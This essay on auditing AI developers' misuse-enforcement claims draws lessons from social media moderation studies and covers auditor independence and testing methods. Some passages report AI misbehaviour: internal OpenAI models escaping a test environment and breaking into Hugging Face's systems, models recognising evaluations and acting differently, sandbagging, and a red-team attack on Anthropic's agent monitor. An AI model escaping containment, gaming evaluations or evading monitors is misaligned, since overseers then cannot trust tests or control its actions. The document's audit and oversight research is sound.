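Auditors can't sample conversations that a developer hasn't kept. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised eligible API customers that it would not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's staff can't read this content even when software flags it. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. The offer doesn't cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), so an auditor could still sample conversations from those versions.

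Suppose that 300,000 of the hypothetical chatbot's million conversations come from zero-retention customers. The auditor samples the other 700,000, finds 9 missed violations per 10,000 conversations, and estimates that the 700,000 contain 630. If the zero-retention customers have the same rate, they add 270. If their rate is ten times as high, they add 2,700. The auditor can't learn their rate by reading more of the 700,000 conversations. The company knows how many requests it processed for these customers, and it should publish that number beside any estimate so readers can see how much of the service the sample left out.

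Misuse can come through business accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic had introduced 30-day data retention with Claude Fable 5 because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in cloud accounts that customers control and sends warnings directly to them. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so later audits will not be able to recover what they asked during that period.

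OpenAI addresses the same problem with Private Safety Processing, software that looks for patterns across a customer's requests. Convective, a consultancy that advises businesses on AI, explains in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that when a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's own storage for 30 days. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

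If the sampling rule picks exchanges at random, a random sample of zero-retention traffic exists for 30 days, but it is spread across the customers. An auditor would have to get each customer's permission before the records expired, and a customer with something to hide could refuse. Alternatively, software could grade the exchanges where they are stored and report a total, much as it now reports alerts. OpenAI couldn't check how often that software was wrong, because its staff can't read the exchanges, so some customers would have to check a few of the labels themselves.

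When a company holds the records, a regulator can prevent it from deleting them. On 8 January 2026 the European Commission extended an order requiring X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. Such an order can't recover conversations that a company never stored. When a company doesn't store conversations, an outsider can still send test requests that break its rules through a zero-retention account, with an eligible customer's help, and count how many the safeguards stop.

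## When the public finds what a company says it removed: evidence from content moderation

Outsiders can often check a social media company's moderation claims without company records or test requests, because anyone can search for posts that the company says it removes. This method is called public rediscovery: outsiders find material or behaviour on the live service that the company claims to catch. Journalists, researchers and regulators have used it against social media companies for years, with mixed success.

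### What 50 banned posts prove

Suppose a social network bans posts that sell fake medicines, and someone finds 50 of them in an hour of searching. If the company had said "we remove all of it", one old post would refute the claim.

The 50 posts the searcher found don't show whether the company removes 95% of such posts, as it claims, because the searcher doesn't know how many were published in total. If sellers published 100,000, a company that removed 95% would still have left 5,000 online, and finding 50 of them would be easy.

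If the company publishes a count of removals, the searcher can calculate the maximum share it could have removed. Suppose the company reports that it removed 400 posts of this kind over the same period. Adding the searcher's 50 finds gives at least 450 posts, so the company removed at most 89% of them, and the 95% claim is false. If the searcher finds another 150, the maximum falls to 67%. But if the company removed 40,000 posts, the first 50 finds lower the maximum only to 99.9% and provide almost no evidence about recall.

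How the searcher found the posts also matters, because a company that catches 95% of violating posts would presumably miss mostly disguised ones. Finding 50 posts that use a drug's ordinary name is therefore stronger evidence against its claim than finding 50 written in code. It is still only a hint, because a service with billions of posts will contain some obvious violations even if its safeguards are excellent.

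The company may also deny that the 50 posts are violations. In 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, 146 examples of scams. Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke the company's rules, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained and described in articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". At that rate, 11 or 12 of the searcher's 50 posts would count as violations. Such a result would reflect the company's rules more than how well it enforces them.

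To calculate a rate, outsiders need a set of items that they chose without knowing what the company would do with them.

### Extremist profiles and Facebook's 99%

In January 2019, an anonymous whistleblower petitioned the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that Facebook had misled its shareholders about extremist content. The National Whistleblower Center's *Stop Terror and Hate Content on Facebook* describes the evidence. The whistleblower searched Facebook for the names of terrorist groups in English and Arabic, picked 12 self-declared supporters whose friend lists were public, and tracked their 3,228 friends' profiles for five months. By December 2018, Facebook had removed fewer than 30% of those profiles, and 38% of the 317 that displayed a terrorist group's flag or symbol in their main photos.

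The centre says this "directly contradicted" Facebook's assurance that it was removing 99% of such content. But Facebook's 99% was a proactive rate, like its later 97% for hate speech. In an Associated Press story, WHYY's *Facebook auto-generates videos celebrating extremist images* (2019), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says that Facebook's systems had flagged 99% of the al-Qaeda and Islamic State content "that we take down" before anyone saw it. That could be true even if Facebook removed only 38% of violating profiles.

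Facebook replied, "We don't claim to find everything." That is correct, but Zuckerberg had followed the 99% figure with "That's what really good looks like" and offered no estimate of how much prohibited material Facebook removed. Many listeners would have understood the figure as the whistleblower did.

The 38% is also an imperfect measure of recall. It probably understates how much Facebook caught overall, because the study couldn't include profiles removed before the study began. But some owners may have deleted their own profiles, in which case Facebook removed fewer than the figure suggests. The study also covered many terrorist groups, whereas Zuckerberg's claim concerned two, and all the profiles came from the friend lists of 12 people. The figure for all 3,228 friends is even weaker evidence, because having an extremist as a friend doesn't show that someone broke the rules.

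The petition's best evidence is therefore about profiles that had already escaped removal and showed a terrorist symbol in a public photo. Facebook left most of them up for another five months, which is a poor result for such easy cases.

The Associated Press did its own check in May 2019 and found that much of the banned content in the study was still online. PBS reported that many of the pages in the AP's story came down only on 25 June, more than six weeks later and a day before a Facebook executive faced questions in Congress. The timing suggests that Facebook was responding to the hearing. Either way, a researcher who rechecked those pages in July would have learned how Facebook handles publicity, but not how well it detects extremists whom no journalist has written about.

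### Political ads that Facebook missed

Facebook requires anyone who runs a political ad to declare it as political and show who paid for it. If an advertiser doesn't, Facebook is supposed to notice and take the ad down. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) measured how often Facebook did this.

The researchers used Facebook's Ad Library, a public website that lists every ad currently running. Between July 2020 and February 2021, they collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers, checking each advertiser about once a day. Fourteen days after each ad appeared, they checked whether Facebook had marked it as political. They had to collect continuously because a political ad that the advertiser doesn't declare and Facebook doesn't detect disappears from the library when it stops running.

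To count the misses without judging millions of ads one by one, the researchers relied on Facebook's policy that every ad by a candidate, party or other political organisation is political. They identified about 100,000 such advertisers and counted the ads those advertisers had not declared as political. To count wrongful removals, three of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had detected.

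| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of ads from clearly political advertisers ran undeclared and undetected? | 116,963 ÷ 2,593,727 | 4.5% |
| Of the ads these advertisers failed to declare, what share did Facebook detect? | 6,010 ÷ 122,973 | 4.9% |
| Of the American ads Facebook detected, what share were political? | 65 to 134 of 300 | 22–45% |

The last result is a range because the three labellers agreed that 65 ads were political and 166 were not, but couldn't agree on the other 69. The study's headline precision of 45% counts the disputed ads as political, which favours Facebook. Most of the mistakes involved ads for ordinary products, health or COVID-19. A few, such as flagging an ad for a shop called "Mayors", probably came from crude keyword matching.

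Its headline recall of 22% is also generous to Facebook, because it counts correct detections among all advertisers but counts misses only among clearly political ones. Counting both among the same advertisers gives a recall of 4.9%.

Meta told NPR that the findings suggested potential issues with "less than 5 percent of all political ads", as reported in Michigan Public's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021). The figure is arithmetically correct and useful to a voter who wants to know how many political ads lack a disclosure. But advertisers had themselves declared nearly all the ads in Meta's denominator, so Facebook had nothing to detect in those cases. Meta's figure therefore mostly measures how honest advertisers were, whereas the 4.9% measures how Facebook dealt with advertisers who were dishonest or careless.

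Meta could have made a stronger objection, which is that Facebook also reviews ads before they run and outsiders can't see the ones it rejects. It said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States in the months before the 2020 election because the advertisers hadn't completed the required authorisation. Le Pochat and colleagues found 10,940 missed ads from clearly political American advertisers. If each rejection were a separate violation, Facebook would have caught over 99% of American violations, compared with 3.7% when counting only ads that got past the first review. The higher figure is certainly too high, because advertisers can resubmit a rejected ad and the 3.3 million came from all kinds of advertisers. Even so, the study shows only how well Facebook caught the ads its first review had missed.

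The errors also varied widely by country. In the United States, under 1% of the ads from clearly political advertisers ran undeclared and undetected, but in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia the share was between 30% and 45%. During Facebook's temporary ban on American political ads after the election, more than 1,000 advertisers that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

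Le Pochat and colleagues themselves missed about a quarter of the political ads, partly because Facebook's ad library wouldn't load more than 7,800 ads for one advertiser at a time. They also had to trust that the library was complete, which they said they couldn't confirm.

### Buying fake engagement

Researchers can avoid depending on a company's archive if they create the violations themselves. Since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, has paid commercial suppliers for fake likes, comments, views and shares on its own posts, then counted how many the platforms removed. The researchers know the total number of violations they bought, so they can calculate the share removed.

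In the first round, NATO StratCom COE spent €300 on about 54,000 fake interactions, and four in five were still online four weeks later. It also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, but over 95% of those were still active after three weeks. By 2025 the test had grown to about 100,000 interactions on 126 posts. The table combines results from Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, and Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. It gives the share of fake engagement still online after four weeks:

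| Platform | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 99.5% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Instagram | 99.9% | 98.6% | 84.0% |
| TikTok | 97.3% | 99.9% | 68.1% or 83.1% |
| VKontakte | 99.9% | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| X | 82.3% | 61.9% | 43.4% |
| YouTube | 90.0% | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

TikTok has two figures for 2025 because the report's text and table give different numbers. All six previously tested platforms improved whichever figure is used, but only X removed more than half of the fake engagement.

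The result depends heavily on what the researchers count. In 2025, VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure while most of the fake engagement still made posts look popular.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk think the 2024 purchases probably escaped notice because they were small. If so, the platforms may do better against large campaigns than the table suggests. However, X removed far more than the others that year, so platforms can detect small purchases. Someone running a large campaign could also split it into small ones.

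In 2025 TikTok was the only company to discuss the results with the researchers, and it cited those results as evidence of its progress. After the researchers shared some of the manipulated posts with TikTok, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the ones they hadn't shared.

### Scam ads and the searches regulators ran

The Meta documents, which Reuters first reported on in November 2025, give the clearest account of a company cleaning up the part of its service that outsiders were checking. A December 2024 document estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Another projected that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

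Meta called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads. The company said the true number was lower but declined to give it. It pointed to 134 million scam ads removed so far in 2025 and a 58% fall in users' reports of scam ads over 18 months.

Neither figure measures recall. The 134 million are ads and the 15 billion are showings of ads, and a single ad can be shown millions of times, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams or because users have stopped reporting them. According to a 2023 document, Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week about scam messages, which would discourage reporting. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams.

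Without a published figure, regulators ran their own test. In 2024, Japanese officials searched Meta's Ad Library for scams, and Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to a December 2025 Reuters story republished by Carrier Management, a Meta document described the searches as a "simple test" of how well the company tackled scams.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up, both from the ad library and from Meta's platforms. The documents describe this as managing "prevalence perception". Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not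 impose the verification rule.

Meta then used the method elsewhere, with a list of keywords for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that any ad that appeared in a search went through Meta's enforcement checks again.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said removing scam ads was not misleading because the company was deleting them from its whole system rather than just hiding them. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform.

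Stone is right that deleting a scam ad is enforcement, and some people in Japan were presumably spared a fraud. But suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and 500 of them contain words the regulator searches for. If staff delete those 500, the regulator's count falls to zero while the number of scam ads falls by only 5%. Before the cleanup, the search was a rough guide to the total, because the company had no reason to treat those 500 ads differently from the rest. Once the company knows the search terms, a falling count shows only that it has dealt with ads containing them.

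Regulators can change their search terms without warning and compare the results with those from the old terms. If the old terms find nothing and the new ones find 40 scams, the cleanup was mainly limited to ads the old terms would find. This test is imperfect in Meta's library because the first search triggers new checks on the ads it finds, so a second search may show fewer scams than users see. Regulators could avoid this problem by asking volunteers to record the ads in their own feeds.

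A national count can also miss harm that moves to other countries. Taiwan forced Meta to verify advertisers, and Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. But Meta's system then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries. A Taiwanese regulator would have measured a real improvement in Taiwan, though some of the fraud had only moved elsewhere.

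Reuters also ran a test in which a reporter, Jeff Horwitz, bought ads promising an absurd 10% weekly return on investments. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users. Horwitz placed them through agencies with access to accounts that Meta's enforcement systems treat leniently, so the result doesn't show what would happen to an ordinary advertiser. But the test revealed a lenient route that outsiders could not have found by searching the library for familiar scams.

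### Twitter's spam figure and EY's audit

The public cannot check some company figures by searching. Twitter told shareholders that spam accounts made up less than 5% of its users, a figure that had not changed in its filings since 2013, according to TechCentral. In May 2022 Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy the company, disputed the figure. He said he would test it by checking 100 random followers of Twitter's own account, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported.

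The sample was too small, since five spam accounts in 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. It was also drawn from the wrong population, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Twitter's claim was about people who use the service daily, and the followers of one account include people who haven't logged in for years.

Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, replied that the company's reviewers examined thousands of accounts, and that outsiders couldn't make the estimate because of the "critical need to use both public and private information" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). That reason is plausible, because an outsider can't tell which accounts are active each day, and a person who posts rarely and never added a photo can look just like a bot.

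Musk's test couldn't refute the 5% figure, but if Agrawal was right, nobody outside the company could confirm it either. Twitter's explanation gave the public no new reason to believe the figure. An auditor with access to the private data could have checked it by drawing a random sample of daily users and repeating the labelling.

Meta brought in auditors to check its enforcement figures. When it released the result, it said it didn't think "we should grade our own homework". Meta promised the audit in August 2020 and chose EY in May 2021, according to *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020). EY's report, which covered the last quarter of 2021, came out 21 months after that promise.

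EY's favourable opinion did not cover the labelling of posts and was based on criteria that Meta had specified. The report, published by Meta, also warns that different acceptable measurement methods can produce "materially different measurements". In 2019, according to Meta's *Getting better at measurement*, a group of outside academics had considered the separate question of whether Meta's chosen measures were informative.

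The audit would not have helped the Japanese officials, because an audit of published figures can't test a figure the company doesn't publish.

### From posts to chats

AI developers can make the same replies as social media companies. If a test finds that a chatbot writes most of the phishing messages it is asked for, the developer could answer that 99.9% of its conversations are harmless. Like Meta's reply on political ads, this would mostly count cases in which there was nothing for the safeguards to catch. If a developer's usage policy doesn't cover what an outsider found, the developer can also say that the finding doesn't show a violation of its rules, as Meta's staff did about most of the Singaporean scams.

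The methods carry over less well to chatbots, because conversations are private. Outside researchers can't follow 317 suspicious users for five months or collect every conversation that 100,000 customers had. Grok's images on X were an exception because they were public. Of the three studies, only the one that bought fake engagement has a close equivalent for chatbots, the mystery-shopper test.

Someone who finds a scam ad on Facebook knows that a scammer placed it and that Facebook let it run. A tester who gets a phishing message from a chatbot learns that the safeguards can fail, but not whether any real user has tried the same thing. However, the tester also sees the refusals, whereas Le Pochat and colleagues couldn't see the ads that Facebook had rejected.

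A harmful chatbot answer is also harder to confirm than a harmful post, because a chatbot may answer the same request differently each time, while everyone who opens a link to a post sees the same thing. Suppose a request gets a harmful answer 5% of the time. A company that tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no harmful answer, and could then honestly say that it couldn't reproduce the problem. The tester should therefore keep the whole conversation, repeat the request many times and report how often the answer was harmful. The company can look up the original conversation in its logs, if it keeps them.

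Timing also matters more for chatbots than for social media. Le Pochat and colleagues found about 55,000 political ads that Facebook detected only after they had run for over a week or had finished running. Late detection at least put those ads in the public archive, and taking down a post that is still online protects people who haven't seen it. But a chatbot user gets a harmful answer within seconds and still has it after being banned.

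The lesson from Japan applies even more to AI, because a developer that knows a tester's prompts can train its model or its classifiers on them. Besides adding new scenarios in each round, testers can check for this by disclosing only some of their findings. Suppose 60 phishing scenarios get past the safeguards. The tester gives the developer a random 30, waits a month and tries all 60 again. If 2 of the disclosed scenarios and 4 of the others still work, the developer has probably fixed the underlying weakness. If 2 of the disclosed scenarios and 27 of the others still work, it has fixed only the examples, as TikTok did with the posts it was shown. When a failure could get someone killed, testers should disclose all their findings at once and write new scenarios for the retest.

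## Independence, secrecy and permission to test

The methods described so far depend on testers being free to use them properly. But the developer may be paying the tester, may know which accounts the tester is using, and may ban the tester for breaking the usage policy. Any of these can make a result unreliable even when the calculations are correct.

### Who pays, who picks the questions and who publishes

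Suppose a developer claims that its chat app blocks 95% of phishing requests, but the true rate is 90%. A tester plants 100 phishing requests and rejects the claim if the app fails to block 10 or more. This test would expose the false claim 55% of the time. If the developer hires three firms and each runs the test honestly, there is an 83% chance that at least one will not reject the claim. A developer that controls publication can then publish only that firm's report.

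Payment can also affect an auditor's judgement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rules for auditing frontier developers, the companies whose models are at most about a year behind the best. They would ban fees that depend on the result, but consider this insufficient because an auditor who hopes for more work from the same company still has a reason to please it. In other fields, people start to doubt an auditor's independence when 10% or 15% of its annual fees come from one client. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below that because there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would prefer that developers stop paying their auditors directly, and wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

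Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the rules they propose would restrict how such organisations earn money.

Who chooses the questions can affect an assessor's independence as much as who provides the money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says outside assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, test its safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

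An assessor might check the 95% phishing figure by rerunning the developer's 500 prompts. That would catch a scoring error, as the Forum says replication often does, but it couldn't show how the safeguards handle phishing requests the developer hadn't thought of. SecureBio's 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol differed so much from OpenAI's own scores partly because SecureBio wrote its own questions.

The Forum leaves the timing and depth of an assessment largely to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, decide what counts as a failure, and widen the audit when they find something unexpected. Their approach is better for checking a published misuse figure, because the developer chose the figure and shouldn't also choose the only test of it. The Forum's approach makes more sense when a developer wants private help improving its tests.

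### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor. Applied to the phishing claim, the levels would support roughly these statements:

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could say about the 95% | What could still be wrong |
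|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, with test access to one system and some internal documents | We tested the version we were given and found no obvious sign that the figure is wrong | The company may have misdescribed its methods or its product |
| 2: moderate | Months, with internal records, samples of test logs and staff interviews | We repeated part of the company's test, got a similar figure, and checked that customers use the same model | There may be problems in records we didn't sample, or deliberate fraud |
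| 3: high | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The figure has held up all year, and we could examine anything we wanted | The company may have tampered with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, several audit teams and surprise inspections | The figure is right even if the company tried to deceive us | Someone may have found a way to cheat that nobody has thought of |

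A level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, according to the paper's very rough estimates. Level 3 and 4 audits could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 "the peak of current practices in AI". At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They tested a model once and didn't retest it when the company changed it, and few examined the safeguards around it. Published reports often left out the methods, and sometimes the evaluators' names. METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first audits to reach level 1, according to the paper. An auditor at level 2 would rely mainly on evidence gathered directly over several months.

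Access improved during 2026, but even the firms that tested GPT-5.6 saw no record of other customers' requests, so they couldn't have audited a figure about real misuse at level 2.

A high level of assurance also can't make up for a badly chosen figure, such as Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech. And an audit doesn't stay valid for long. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to expire automatically when the company makes an important change to the model or its safeguards. SecureBio got very different scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro only weeks apart, so an audit of the first score would have been out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

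### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

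The second visit shows that being on site doesn't guarantee enough access. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Neither assessment dealt with misuse by customers, and Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks of AI that developers use internally. But the same kind of access would help an evaluator audit a misuse figure, because the evaluator could read ban records and question the reviewers as well as sample the logs. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. Whether these evaluators can check enforcement figures will depend on the terms they agree with the companies.

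Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not criticism, and the evaluator would tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions. None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 promised evaluators this kind of freedom to publish.

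Evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may become too sympathetic to them. Financial auditors face the same problem, and Brundage and colleagues suggest adopting some of their remedies, such as a waiting period before anyone moves between the auditor and the company. A second team that has never worked on site could also regrade some of the conversations.

### Developers' reasons for limits

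Developers have good reasons not to let outsiders see everything. A visitor could leak or steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards. Evaluators in the developer's office may also come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. Customers' conversations are private. A precise account of what a classifier misses could help people get past it, which is why the Frontier Model Forum says documentation for outside reviewers must balance completeness against security.

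Most of these are reasons to control how an auditor works, and other industries have ways of doing that. A company considering buying another often has a "clean team" read the confidential records, and keeps that team away from decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, vetting them and limiting what they can take away. Software could eventually let auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

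Security risk is a much weaker reason for keeping the results secret. A fraudster who reads that an app blocks 80% of phishing requests learns very little about how to write one that gets through. Publishing the figure might attract more fraudsters to the app, but the auditor can deal with that by first giving the company a few weeks to improve its safeguards.

An audit wouldn't be worth much if it couldn't report embarrassing or unlawful things, though developers may also understandably worry that evaluators will find them. The staff time an audit takes is a fairer objection, because staff who answer an auditor's questions have less time to investigate real misuse. This would affect a small developer more than OpenAI.

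### When the developer or the model recognises a test

A developer that recognises a tester's account can treat it differently from other accounts, as Meta did with the scam ads that it expected regulators to find. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. For example, an employee might notice strange requests from a university and ask a colleague to look into them, and the university's accounts would then get more attention than a fraudster's.

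Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in settings where the developer can't watch or influence the tests. They also want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on the test questions without the auditor's consent. An auditor can check the promise about training by planting canaries, distinctive pieces of text that should appear in a model's answers only if the developer trained it on the test. But an auditor can't use canaries to tell whether an employee read the questions and adjusted a classifier by hand.

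The model may also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to the November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. An auditor therefore can't assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, although this doesn't prove that it refuses harmful requests more often when tested.

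Suppose 60% of a tester's requests look artificial, and the model refuses 98% of those but only 80% of the realistic ones. The tester would report a block rate of about 91%, but the model would block real fraudsters only 80% of the time. Sending more requests in the same mix wouldn't correct the error.

To check whether a model is behaving differently because it is being tested, a tester can write each scenario in two versions, one tidy and one with the typing errors, irrelevant details and changes of subject that real users produce. If the model refuses the tidy versions more often, the realistic ones give the better estimate. The tester can also compare the model's responses to planted requests with its responses to replayed messages from real users. Models sometimes deliberately do worse in tests of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors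 to look for it from level 2 upwards. In a test of safeguards, the concern is instead that the model will be unusually careful.

### Announced and unannounced tests

An announced test can reveal more about why a safeguard failed, while an unannounced one shows what customers normally get. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at level 4. Charnock and colleagues list surprise visits as an option but recommend continuous assessment instead.

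A developer and an auditor can combine announced and secret testing. The developer agrees that a test will take place within the next year, and one or two of its senior employees know whom to call if something goes wrong. Nobody at the company knows the dates. The auditor divides the scenarios at random between accounts that the company knows about and accounts that it doesn't.

If the safeguards stop 96% of 300 requests from the known accounts and 88% of 300 from the others, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, assuming independent trials. The auditor should report the 88% and ask why the safeguards stopped more of the requests from the known accounts.

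Developers can object that secret tests are unfair. The tester may have misread the usage policy, graded harmless answers as violations or used an account with unusual settings, and the company cannot point this out before the result does damage. The disputes over CCDH's grading and the voting test showed that these risks are real.

But the company doesn't need advance warning to correct such mistakes. After the test, the tester can give it the account names, times and conversations, and allow perhaps two weeks for a reply. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors, add context before publication and put its objections on record, but not decide the conclusion.

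### Permission to break the rules

A mystery shopper who asks a chatbot for a phishing message breaks the usage policy that the test is meant to check. The developer can ban the account and, in theory, sue. Even if a lawsuit is unlikely, a doctoral student may not want to risk one, and a researcher who loses an account mid-study may be unable to finish.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who do research in good faith and follow published rules. Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue or threaten to sue. It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and waives any terms of use that would forbid it. Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers'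 accounts, offers an appeal, and restores accounts penalised by mistake. It also promises not to block research because the results might hurt the company.

If the technical safe harbour exempts a tester's accounts from bans, the tester can't measure how quickly the company bans people. The promise to restore accounts avoids this problem, because the company can treat the tester like any other customer and undo the ban after the study.

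A fraudster could also claim to be a researcher after being caught. To guard against this, a tester can lodge a dated plan with a university or another third party before sending any requests. A fraudster is unlikely to have such a plan, and a real researcher's conversations should match it. Brundage and colleagues likewise want protection to depend on the tester's conduct, with any dispute settled afterwards. A company's promise can't make illegal material legal or stop someone else from suing.

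In 2025, Longpre and other colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a central body to forward reports that concern several developers.

Developers could adopt safe harbours without a new law by publishing the promises on their websites. Companies commonly make similar promises to people who report security flaws in their software. Yet in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours for AI research, because fear of bans and lawsuits was deterring researchers. Most of the new access that developers granted in 2026 went to evaluators they had invited, which does not protect journalists or academics whom a company would rather not invite.

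Even a legal right to data may not help much if the company resists. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, wanted to detect accounts advertising "nudify" apps, which make sexualised images of people without their consent. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the nonprofit asked X for data in June 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which entitles researchers to publicly accessible data from very large platforms. X replied that the application hadn't shown a link to the risks named in the law, in the same words it had used to reject many other researchers. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to individual employees, but got no answer.

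This is AlgorithmWatch's account, and X may have had other objections. But the reason X gave is weak, because the law names gender-based violence as one of those risks. Apple and Google gave AlgorithmWatch access to data from their app stores fairly easily. Meta attached burdensome rules to its data, some of which made it harder to report violations.

At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. The fine may persuade other companies to cooperate, but it came about six months after AlgorithmWatch's request, and an AI developer could change its safeguards several times in that period.

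### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission decided that ChatGPT counts as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot subject to the law's strictest rules, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

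It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the law should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as one of the search engine's "related systems", whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

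The wording of the law gives their argument some support. The official text, published by the Council of the EU, requires companies to consider how their terms and conditions, "and their enforcement", affect the risks. If that includes conversations, OpenAI will have to examine how well it enforces its usage policy. Otherwise, most requests for phishing messages or stalking advice will fall outside the assessment.

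The law also requires an independent audit at least once a year, with access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company pays the auditor, and Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the company also selects it. So the auditor still has a commercial reason to avoid upsetting the company.

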